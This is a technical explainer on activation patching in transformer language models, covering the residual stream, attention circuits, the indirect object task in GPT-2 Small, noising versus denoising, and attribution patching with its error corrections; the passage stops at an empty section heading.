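# Studying attention and routing after activation patching in transformers

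## Background: patching, the residual stream and attention

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal activations of a neural network cause a given output. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves an activation, then runs it on a second input, replacing the corresponding activation with the saved one. If the output changes, the activation carried something that the output depended on. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) cites work by Jesse Vig and colleagues in 2020 and Kevin Meng and colleagues in 2022 for the method's use in language models.

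Researchers mostly use patching to search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that together produce one behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the common workflow: pick a behaviour that the model performs reliably, decide what counts as a component, find the components that matter by intervening on them, work out what each one does, and evaluate the resulting circuit. Patching is the method for the third step. The fourth requires some knowledge of how information moves through a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

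### The residual stream

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. In GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 768 entries. It passes through 12 layers, each consisting of an attention layer with 12 heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Neither part replaces the vector; each adds its output to it:

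$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h h(x)_i, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + m(x_i')$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector entering the layer at position $i$, $h(x)_i$ is attention head $h$'s contribution at that position, and $m$ is the MLP. The residual stream is this running sum at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every component reads its input from the stream and adds its result back.

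Since components only add to the stream, what one writes stays there until a later one cancels it. Overwriting the stream at one position at the start of layer 6 therefore replaces everything the embedding and earlier layers wrote there. In the formula, the MLP takes the vector at a single position as its input. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), likewise applies its feed-forward network to each position separately, so only attention can move information from one token's position to another's.

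The vector at a position does not necessarily describe the token at that position, particularly in later layers. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook from the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens, gives the example of a full stop, whose position may hold a summary of the whole sentence. A head that attends to the full stop may be retrieving that summary.

Models such as GPT-2 normalise the vector each time a layer reads it, and they add constant bias terms. The equations here omit both, following Elhage and colleagues, who argue that the weights can absorb them up to a scaling factor that varies with the input.

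### One attention head

A head starts by multiplying the residual stream at each position by three matrices that the model learned in training:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query $q_i$ encodes what position $i$ should match against, the key $k_j$ encodes what position $j$ offers for the match, and the value $v_j$ is the content that position $i$ receives if it attends to $j$. In GPT-2 Small each of these vectors has 64 entries. The attention score is the scaled dot product of a query and a key:

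$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in the key. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, and they suspected that large scores push the next step, the softmax, into a region where gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

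The model has to predict each token from the ones before it, so a causal mask sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$. Softmax then turns the remaining scores for position $i$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

These weights form the attention pattern. Each weight depends on the scores of all the positions, so the weight on one token may change because another token's score changed. For example, if three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score drops to 0, the second position's weight rises to 0.58, even though its own score is unchanged.

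Finally the head takes the weighted sum of the values and projects it back to the width of the residual stream:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O\, r_i$$

Vaswani and colleagues wrote this last step differently. They joined the results of all heads end to end and multiplied them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix, then adding the products, gives the same answer. Because each head's output is a separate term in this sum, a researcher can patch a single head while leaving the other eleven in the layer alone.

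### The QK and OV circuits

Substituting the definitions into one another removes the query, key and value from the equations:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes from the attended positions. Each circuit's matrix is 768 by 768 in GPT-2 Small but has rank at most 64, so a head reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream.

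Elhage and colleagues justify treating the circuits separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with the patterns frozen at the recorded values. In the attention-only toy models they studied, the logits of the second run (the model's raw scores for each possible next token, before conversion to probabilities) are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the nonlinearity is in the choice of where to attend.

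The same split produces odd errors in a one-layer model. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit adds the same thing to the prediction whether the head attends to "keep" from "in" or from "at".

The equations leave out word order, which models encode in several ways. Many models now use rotary position embeddings, which make the matrix linking a query to a key depend on the distance between their positions. A single fixed $W_{QK}$ therefore only partly describes how queries and keys interact in these models.

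### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification, the task that serves as the running example. The sentence "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" should end in "Mary", the indirect object. John, the subject, appears twice, and the two occurrences are called S1 and S2. Choosing the name that appears only once solves the task.

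They measure performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit difference of $d$ means that the model gives the right name $e^d$ times the probability of the wrong one. The TransformerLens demonstration uses eight prompts, made from four sentences with each name in turn as the subject. GPT-2 Small reaches a mean logit difference of 3.55 on them, a probability ratio of about 35. Individual prompts range from 1.72 to 5.77, with 3.34 for the John and Mary sentence above. Across 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56, with the right name more likely than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the model gave the right name only 49% of the probability on average, because such sentences can also continue with words such as "the" or "them".

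That gap is one reason to prefer the logit difference to the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the subtraction cancels the effect of any component that raises both names equally, such as one that detects that a name should come next. The logit difference is also close to linear in the residual stream, so contributions from different components roughly add up. In contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, a patch that damages the model can lower the wrong name's logit and so look like an improvement, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two names separately.

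GPT-2 Small and the indirect object task are now historical teaching material, and later sections report work on current models. They remain useful because researchers already know a good deal about the circuit GPT-2 Small uses for the task, so new methods can be checked against it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested a new methodology this way and recovered the main late-layer heads with about seven minutes of computing on an ordinary processor.

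### Patching step by step

The procedure needs two matched prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study; the corrupted prompt differs from it in one detail that changes the answer. In the demonstration the corrupted partner of the John and Mary sentence is "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to". Both have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other. There are then three runs:

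1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher runs it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one chosen activation with its value from the clean run.

Recovery expresses the result as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

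$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The logit difference $LD$ is always taken in the same order. For the sentence above, it is Mary minus John even when "John" is the right answer. On the eight prompts, the clean mean is 3.55 and the corrupted mean is −3.55, a gap of 7.10. The two means are exact opposites because the corrupted set is the same eight prompts with each pair exchanged. A patch that brings the logit difference to 0, where the model favours neither name, has a recovery of 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a recovery of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Negative values mean it pushed the model further towards the wrong name, and values above 1 mean it overshot the clean run.

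Repeating the patched run for every layer and position shows where the decisive information is. In the demonstration, this information moves from the second subject token to the final "to" at around layers 7 and 8.

Any such map shows only what differs between the two prompts. Components that recognise "John" and "Mary" as names behave the same way in both runs, so patching them changes nothing, even if the task depends on them. The choice of corrupted prompt also determines which differences the map combines. Replacing "John" with "Mary" at S2 changes both the indirect object's name and its position, from second-mentioned to first-mentioned. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using "Mary and John … Mary" instead, which changes the name but keeps the indirect object second.

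Some early work added random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar tokens on a factual recall task in GPT-2 XL, patching groups of MLP layers. With noise, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16, and the peak was two to five times as high as with token swaps. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text does not produce, and offer tentative evidence for this from the indirect object task. They recommend swapping tokens.

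### Denoising and noising

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run, as in the three steps above, is called denoising. It tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher copies a corrupted activation into a clean run and sees whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain it. The two methods can pick out different components.

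Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a hypothetical circuit in which components A and B feed component C, and only C affects the output. The researcher patches one component at a time.

| Circuit | Denoising finds | Noising finds |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C only | A, B and C |
| C = A OR B | A, B and C | C only |

In the AND circuit, C needs both inputs, so noising either one breaks it. Denoising only A has no effect because B still has its corrupted value. In the OR circuit, C needs only one clean input, so denoising A alone restores the output. Noising A alone has no effect because B is still intact.

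Real transformers contain both structures. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND circuit, while backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the usual head, behave like an OR circuit. The compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head still showed up under noising, but with a much lower score.

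Denoising can also miss parts of a circuit, which they illustrate with a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer turns the combination into "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the effects of everything before it. A successful denoising patch therefore identifies only a cross-section of the circuit, and components upstream of it may matter just as much.

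*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalises the example by adding a third type of gate, the ADDER, whose inputs each contribute to the output. It proves that noising recovers AND and ADDER gates completely but OR gates only partly, while denoising recovers OR and ADDER gates completely but AND gates only partly. Most circuit discovery methods rely on noising, so they tend to miss redundant components. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running both and comparing the results, which takes little extra compute. Running the other direction seems the obvious next check after a sweep in only one.

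Some problems remain even when patching is run in both directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a patch may carry several correlated variables, that the patched state may be one the model would never reach by itself, and that the explanation may hold only for a narrow set of prompts. Patching a component in either direction also doesn't show which later components used its output. Finding those components requires a finer intervention such as path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen component downstream.

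## Why attention is the next target after a residual-stream sweep

### Reading the heat map

A residual-stream sweep gives one recovery value for each layer and token position. Researchers usually plot the values as a heat map, with a row for each layer and a column for each position. The TransformerLens demonstration covers 12 layers and 15 positions, so its map has 180 cells, each from a separate patching run. Each patch overwrites the vector as it enters a layer, so a patch in row 7 includes the output of layers 0 to 6 but not of layer 7.

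Much of the map can be predicted without running the model. The two John and Mary prompts differ only at S2, the second mention of the subject, so patching S2 in row 0 turns one prompt into the other, and recovery there must be 1. Positions before S2 have identical vectors in both runs because the causal mask keeps later tokens from affecting them, so recovery there must be 0 in every row. The model's prediction comes from the final position, so patching that position after the last layer must restore the clean output.

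The results between these fixed points are a finding about the model. Nanda discusses the map in *Attribution Patching*, which mainly introduces a faster approximation to activation patching. Patching S2 has a large effect until layers 7 and 8, where its effect falls and the effect of patching the final "to" rises. Patching the tokens in between has little effect at any layer. The information goes straight to the final token instead of stopping at "gave" or "bag", and most of the move happens in those two layers. A handoff is a move like this from one position to another.

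Patching a token can stop having an effect at later layers even though the token's vector still holds the information. The vector at S2 may well encode the name after layer 8, but patching it has no effect once later components have stopped reading it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a similar fade in a model that answers questions about pictures made of panels. The study patched every text token at every layer between two runs with different questions and pictures, and recorded which letter the model answered. At the token that names a shape, patches up to layer 15 transferred the question, so the model answered the other run's question about the patched run's picture. Around layer 20, they transferred a pointer to one panel in 36.1% of cases. This effect then faded because attention heads had already read the token. The pointer reappeared at a later colon, where patching transferred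 it in 78.6% of cases at layer 24. From layer 30, patching the colon copied the other run's answer.

A single recovery score would have hidden these differences in what the patch transferred, so it helps to record each patch's answer as well as its score. Averaging over prompts also helps. Nanda notes that a fixed bias in GPT-2 Small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", roughly a third of the logit difference in the example. Running every pair in both directions cancels this bias.

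### What can cause a handoff

In a standard transformer, MLPs and normalisation act on each position separately, so only attention can carry the effect of a patch at position $s$ to a later position $j$. Any recovery from patching a position other than the last therefore means that attention in the patched layer or a later one carried the effect towards the output.

The equations from the previous section show what the head may have done. If the patch adds $\delta$ to the vector at $s$, and $\tilde{A}$ is the attention pattern after the patch, one head's output at $j$ changes by

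$$\Delta h_j = \tilde{A}_{js}\, W_{OV}\,\delta \;+\; \sum_{i \le j} \left(\tilde{A}_{ji} - A_{ji}\right) W_{OV}\, x_i$$

The first term is new content that the head copies from $s$. The second comes from a change in where the head attends, which can also alter how much it copies from every other position. A residual patch at $s$ changes both the key and the value there, so the heat map combines the two terms and can't show whether an effect came from the copied content or the attention pattern.

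The patched vector also combines the outputs of many components. At the start of layer 9 in GPT-2 Small, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of 108 attention heads and nine MLPs. The tutorial *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* (2025) recommends the sweep as a first pass for finding where the decisive information is, but warns that it does not identify the component responsible. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise advise starting with the residual stream, then patching smaller components, and finally testing the connections between them.

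The simplest refinement is to patch the output of each attention layer and each MLP separately. In the TransformerLens demonstration, early attention layers matter at S2 and later ones, especially layers 7 and 8, matter at the final token, as expected from the handoff between these positions. The MLPs matter little, except for MLP 0. The notebook suggests that MLP 0 acts as an extension of the embedding in GPT-2 Small, which would explain why it matters at S2, the only position where the input tokens differ. The next refinement is to patch individual heads, which narrows the search within a layer.

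Even within those two layers, the map doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. Nanda suggests that the model could either detect at S2 that "John" is a repeat and send that fact to the final token, or send the name itself and do the comparison there. Both would show the same movement of information from S2 to the final token on the map. Work on the circuit supports the first possibility, but that evidence came from studying the attention heads rather than the map.

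The same reasoning applies in larger models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how a Llama model does arithmetic with weekdays, months and hours. In the weekday task, patching the token for the starting day stopped having an effect after layer 17, which suggested that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last token. The number to add reached the last token earlier, at layer 15. Because the number always arrived first, the last position never held the day alone, so a residual patch there couldn't isolate it. Finding the two transfers required prompt pairs that varied the day and the number separately.

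However, the argument only shows that attention moved the information, not that one head or a handful moved most of it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examined models counting how often a letter appears in a word. Information moved from the word and the letter to later tokens, starting in the middle layers. But across 1,000 samples in Qwen2.5-3B, no head had a strong or consistent effect when patched, and none had an interpretable attention pattern specialised for the transfer. The study concludes that the information is fragmented across many heads. A clear handoff on the heat map is a good reason to look for important heads, but the search may not find any.

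### Matching brackets in a two-layer model

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, located a handoff in transformers small enough to leave few alternatives, with two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained the models on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]), with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, a model needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be many tokens back. For pairs at least ten positions apart, the models were right 98.2% to 100% of the time.

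For the corrupted run, they changed the type of one opening bracket and kept only cases where this made the model predict the wrong closing bracket. They then patched the residual stream at five points: after the embedding, and after the attention and MLP steps of each layer. This separates attention from the MLP within a layer, which a map with one row per layer cannot do. At the closing bracket's position, recovery was essentially 0 at every point up to the end of layer 0, then 1 immediately after layer-1 attention. Patching neighbouring positions had a negligible effect.

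The perfect recovery after layer-1 attention was guaranteed, because only one MLP and the output step remain, and both use just the restored vector at that position. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. The recovery of 0 before layer-1 attention was not guaranteed, since layer-0 attention could have fetched the bracket type instead. In one training run with a different random seed, the specialised attention was in layer 0.

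Other evidence points to layer-1 attention. In the main models, it puts 0.98 to 0.997 of its weight on the correct opening bracket, compared with about 0.013 if the weight were spread evenly. On harder versions of the task, blocking that connection reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 1.4 points.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the information that a researcher can read from its residual stream. They trained linear probes, simple models that predict a property from an activation, to recover nesting depth and the distance between tokens in the nesting structure. The predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Removing the two dimensions most relevant to distance had no measurable effect on accuracy, whereas removing two random dimensions lowered it by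 about 20 points. Removing eight dimensions lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they were the most relevant to distance and by 48.5 points when they were random. Removing the depth directions also had little effect.

A further test suggests that the model does use depth and distance. When Sharma and colleagues removed the corresponding directions from the queries and keys in layer 1, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They ran this test without the random-direction comparison they used for the residual stream, so it is hard to say how specific the effect is. Timing may explain why this result seems to conflict with the residual-stream result. The probes read the output of the final layer, and if the residual-stream removal was also done there, the model had already computed layer-1 attention. Directions that are unnecessary at that point may still have helped determine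 where the head attended.

Both this task and a sentence version, in which a verb had to agree with its subject, depend on finding one earlier token. Sharma and colleagues point out that this may favour sparse attention, and that tasks that combine several pieces of information could show less clear-cut patterns.

### Addition in Llama-3: where token routing ends

Attention is sometimes the right target in only part of the network. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) studied addition in the base version of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. In each prompt, the model had to add two numbers below 1,000 whose sum was between 200 and 999, so that the answer fitted in a single token. It answered about 99% correctly.

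A sweep over single positions would be awkward here because the answer depends on two numbers at different positions, and patching only one of them would at best produce a mixture of the two sums. Yan took pairs of different problems and replaced either the last token's vector or the vectors at all the other positions together with those from the other problem. A patch counted as successful only if the model then gave the other problem's exact sum. Up to layer 16, patching the other positions succeeded about 99% of the time and patching the last token never did. From layer 17 on, patching the last token always succeeded and patching the other positions almost never did.

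This shows where the decisive information is, but later layers might still need attention for something else. Yan tested this by zeroing the output of every attention layer from a chosen layer onward, on problems the intact model solved. Accuracy fell to about 0% when the zeroing started at layer 17 and stayed at 99.9% or more when it started at layer 18.

The paper's two sets of measurements agree that the boundary is layer 17. Each patch overwrites a layer's output, so a last-token patch that fails after layer 16 and works after layer 17 means that the transfer finishes in layer 17. This is also the last layer whose attention the model needs. The paper's text, however, gives the boundary as both layer 16 and layer 17, and it contradicts the paper's table by stating that removing attention from layer 17 onwards is harmless.

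An earlier paper, *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025), found almost the same boundary in the same model by another method. Using problems with three numbers, such as 42 + 20 − 15, it replaced each token's state after the first 15 layers with an average over other prompts containing that token. This removed any information about the specific numbers elsewhere in the prompt. The last token could then attend to the others only in layers 15 and 16 (counting from 0), and after that only to itself and the start-of-text token. These two layers match Yan's measurements, and the restricted model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model solved. It did worse on multiplication, solving only 71% of the problems that the full model solved.

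After the boundary, the remaining processing happens at one position without attention, so the MLP layers are the next target. Patching alone doesn't show how much arithmetic they still have to do, because a vector containing both numbers would transfer the answer just as well as one containing the finished sum. In later experiments, Yan edited the last token's vector to try to change one digit of the answer, for example from 423 to 453. These edits worked at layers 24 to 26, which suggests that the digits of the sum are present by then.

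Two studies that read intermediate vectors as if they were the model's output support a similar division of labour between attention and MLPs. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that the numbers in a problem became readable at the final position after certain attention layers, and never after an MLP. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) found that in LLaMA 3.2-3B, the intermediate result of a longer calculation became the top prediction only after an MLP. Removing attention from a layer after layer 19 had little effect, while removing it from layer 0 made 95.7% of answers wrong. These removal results are firmer evidence, because the model does not necessarily use the information a researcher can read at a layer.

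Yan's boundary applies to one model giving one-token answers. When a model writes a longer answer, each new token can attend to the earlier ones, and routing may begin again.

### Choosing the next experiment

A sweep tracks only what differs between the two prompts, so interpreting the map starts with the choice of pair. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, and patching from an Italian version traces the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" traces which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

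The indirect object task also gives different maps for different prompt pairs. Munigety changed the names while keeping their order, and found positive recovery at the indirect object's position throughout the network. Recovery at that position must be 0 in Nanda's map, because the token there is the same in both prompts. The final position became active by layers 10 and 11 in Munigety's map, later than in Nanda's. The two pairs trace different transfers within the same circuit. Munigety's traces the names themselves, which late heads copy to the end, while Nanda's traces which name is repeated.

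Attention heads can still be routing information after the final column of the map turns bright. In Nanda's map, the difference between the prompts has reached the final token by the end of layer 8, but heads in layer 9 and later still copy "Mary" from earlier in the sentence. The map doesn't show this because "Mary" is in the same place in both prompts. Removing attention from layer 9 onwards would probably ruin the answer, unlike removing it after layer 17 in Yan's addition task. The removal test is therefore worth running before turning to the MLPs.

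| Shape of the heat map | Next step |
|---|---|
| The effect leaves one column and appears in a later one within a few layers | Patch the attention heads in those layers, at the position where the information arrives |
| The effect moves gradually over many layers | Patch heads singly and in groups, since many may share the work |
| The effect stays at one earlier position for many layers before it moves | Patch attention and MLP outputs separately at that position to find what processes the information there |
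| Only the final column still has an effect after a certain layer | Remove attention from that layer onwards; if the answer survives, study the MLPs at the final position, and if not, keep working on attention |
| No single position has much effect, although the prompts give different answers | Patch several positions together, and run the sweep in the noising direction as well |
| The final column is the only one with an effect, starting from the first row | Choose prompts that differ before the final token, because this pair cannot reveal a handoff |
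| Recovery values are erratic, and the clean and corrupted outputs are nearly equal | Choose a pair with a larger gap, because recovery divides by that gap |
| The effect is clear, but the prompts differ in several ways at once | Make a separate pair for each difference and repeat the sweep |

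## Finding the heads that carry the information

A handoff on the heat map narrows the next experiment to a few layers, where the information moved, and one position, where it arrived. From there the search goes from large components to small ones:

1. Patch the output of each whole attention layer at the arrival position. This shows which layers bring the information in, and gives a reference value for the heads inside them.
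2. Within those layers, patch the output of one head at a time at the same position.
3. Rank the heads by recovery and patch the top two together, then the top three, and so on, until the set recovers about as much as the whole layers did.

Patching one head changes only that head's term in the residual stream's sum, and the model then recomputes everything downstream. Many researchers instead overwrite $r_i$, the weighted sum of values before the output projection, which has the same effect because $W_O$ is fixed. Either way, the patch replaces both where the head attended and what it copied. The next section explains how to separate the two.

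In Munigety's version of the indirect object task, the final position became active by layers 10 and 11, which points to heads in layers 9 and 10. When Munigety patched each head's output at the final position, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) had the highest recovery, at 1.02, followed by 9.6 and 10.0. Head 10.7 had a strongly negative recovery.

Single-head recoveries need not add up to 1, because some heads lower the logit difference and each patch also changes what later components compute. Head 9.9 can therefore have a recovery of 1.02 even though other heads contribute. Wang and colleagues found the same three heads with a stricter test that measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, excluding any effect through later heads. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Replacing the output of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the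 logit difference, while replacing that of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

Munigety calls 10.7 a backup head and presents this as agreeing with earlier work, but Wang and colleagues classify it as a negative name mover and put backup heads in a separate group. Name movers attend to a name and raise its logit, while negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to and so should produce a negative recovery. Wang and colleagues checked this by computing what each head would write if it attended entirely to one name. For the three name movers, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time. For the negative name movers, it was there 98% of the time with the sign of the output flipped, compared with 12% for an average head.

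When the two prompts differ only in the second mention of the subject, patching finds a different group of heads, in layers 7 and 8 (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10).

### Attribution patching

Patching heads one by one is cheap in GPT-2 Small but soon becomes expensive. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each of them at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from a gradient. For an activation $a$ and a metric $M$ such as the logit difference, the estimate is

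$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes, and the bracket is the size of the patch. Their product is the effect the patch would have if the rest of the network were linear. Dividing this product by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs estimates the recovery.

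Attribution patching needs two forward passes, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, and a backward pass on the corrupted run to get the gradients for every activation in the network. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates that the method reduces compute about 30,000-fold in the GPT-2 XL example.

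Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the indirect object task. The estimates were close for head outputs and most layer outputs, but poor for the residual stream and MLP 0. A linear approximation works best for small changes, and because of layer normalisation, a change's size matters relative to the rest of the stream. One head's output is usually a small part of the stream, whereas a residual patch replaces all of it.

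The estimates also closely match measured effects for head outputs in a much larger model. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied the task of completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. Across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, estimated and measured effects correlated at 0.983, and the two rankings shared 95% of their top 20 heads. The researchers then relied on the estimates for their other 16 models.

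In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) recommend using attribution patching as a filter. They rank components by estimated effect, then run real patches in that order, starting with the largest. This removes false positives, but the search may never reach a component whose estimate is wrongly low. To bound what they missed, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and check for any effect.

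After a residual sweep narrows the search to a few layers, filtering heads with attribution patching may be unnecessary. Llama-3.1-70B has 64 heads per layer, so testing every head in five layers at one position takes 320 runs per prompt pair. Attribution patching is more useful when the transfer of information is spread over many layers, or when the search includes queries, keys and individual neurons.

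### Saturated attention and other errors

Queries and keys are where attribution patching most needs correcting. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, and the first token's attention score exceeds the second's by $g$. The softmax gives the first token a weight of

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

At $g = 8$ the weight is 0.9997. If a patch to the query lowers $g$ to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope at $g = 8$ is $A(1-A)$, or about 0.0003, and multiplying it by the change in $g$ of −10 gives an estimated fall of only 0.003. The patch moves most of the head's attention, but the estimate is too small by a factor of about 260 because the softmax is saturated at $g = 8$ and its gradient there is close to zero.

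*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. The second token starts with a weight of 0.0003, for which the rule gives 8, exactly the change at which the two tokens have equal weights.

Running the estimate in the other direction would catch this case. At $g = -2$ the slope is 0.105, so the estimated rise for a change of +10 is 1.05, fairly close to the true 0.88. This would not help if the gap moved from 8 to −8, because both ends are saturated.

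Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives among queries and keys in Pythia-12B. Their corrected method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. They work in the noising direction, so for a query they combine the corrupted query with the clean keys, find the new attention weights, and multiply the change in each weight by its gradient:

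$$\hat{\Delta}_Q = \sum_k \left(A^{\text{patched}}_{ik} - A_{ik}\right) \frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{ik}}$$

In the two-token example, the bracket for the first token now equals the true value, −0.88. A key can affect every position that attends to it, so its estimate also sums over those positions. A naive computation for keys grows with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square, and the whole correction then takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On the prompt pair they plot for Pythia-12B, the correction accounted for most of the improvement over plain attribution patching.

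AtP\* also addresses cancellation errors. A component may raise the logit difference directly and lower it through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total shrinks to 0.0025. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Among MLP neurons, two of the three worst false negatives that this corrected had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so it needs a different explanation.

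A third problem arises when several tokens offer the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* is the title of a 2025 paper that derives it from the softmax. Writing $g_k$ for the gradient of the metric with respect to the weight on token $k$, the gradient with respect to the score of token $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \,(g_j - g_k)$$

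If the tokens with most of the weight all have similar values of $g$, the differences nearly cancel. For example, a head may split its attention between two mentions of the same name. Lowering the score of one mention moves weight to the other, and the output barely changes. A real patch to one key would also have little effect, so the remedy is to patch both keys together.

### Errors further downstream

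Even an exact softmax at the patched head leaves the rest of the network to the linear approximation. This matters for head outputs, because a head may act mainly by changing the queries of later heads, whose own softmax may be saturated. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such downstream effects cause most of the error. They write the true effect of a patch $\delta$ as

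$$\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The first term is the usual estimate. The second contains the Hessian $H$, which describes how the gradient changes with the activation. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched component, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates for MLP neurons using the neurons' own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

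Computing the second term takes one extra backward pass. Its size relative to the first term gives a reliability score, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For large patches, splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%.

The two-token example shows why the steps matter, assuming the output depends linearly on the attention weight:

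| Method | Estimated change in weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the starting point | −0.003 |
| Gradient plus one second-order term | −0.02 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.95 |
| Recomputed softmax, as in AtP\* | −0.88 (exact) |

A single second-order correction barely helps. The reliability score would be about 5, however, so the estimate would at least be flagged as unsafe.

Zhang and Wang count AtP\* among the local fixes that miss downstream error, but the baselines they name are Integrated Gradients, Integrated Hessians and GIM, so this is not a direct test of AtP\*. Their result for neurons doesn't show whether AtP\* misses this error either, because AtP\* recomputes the softmax instead of approximating its curvature. Their correction and the one in AtP\* address different parts of the network, so a researcher could use both.

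### When no single head has an effect

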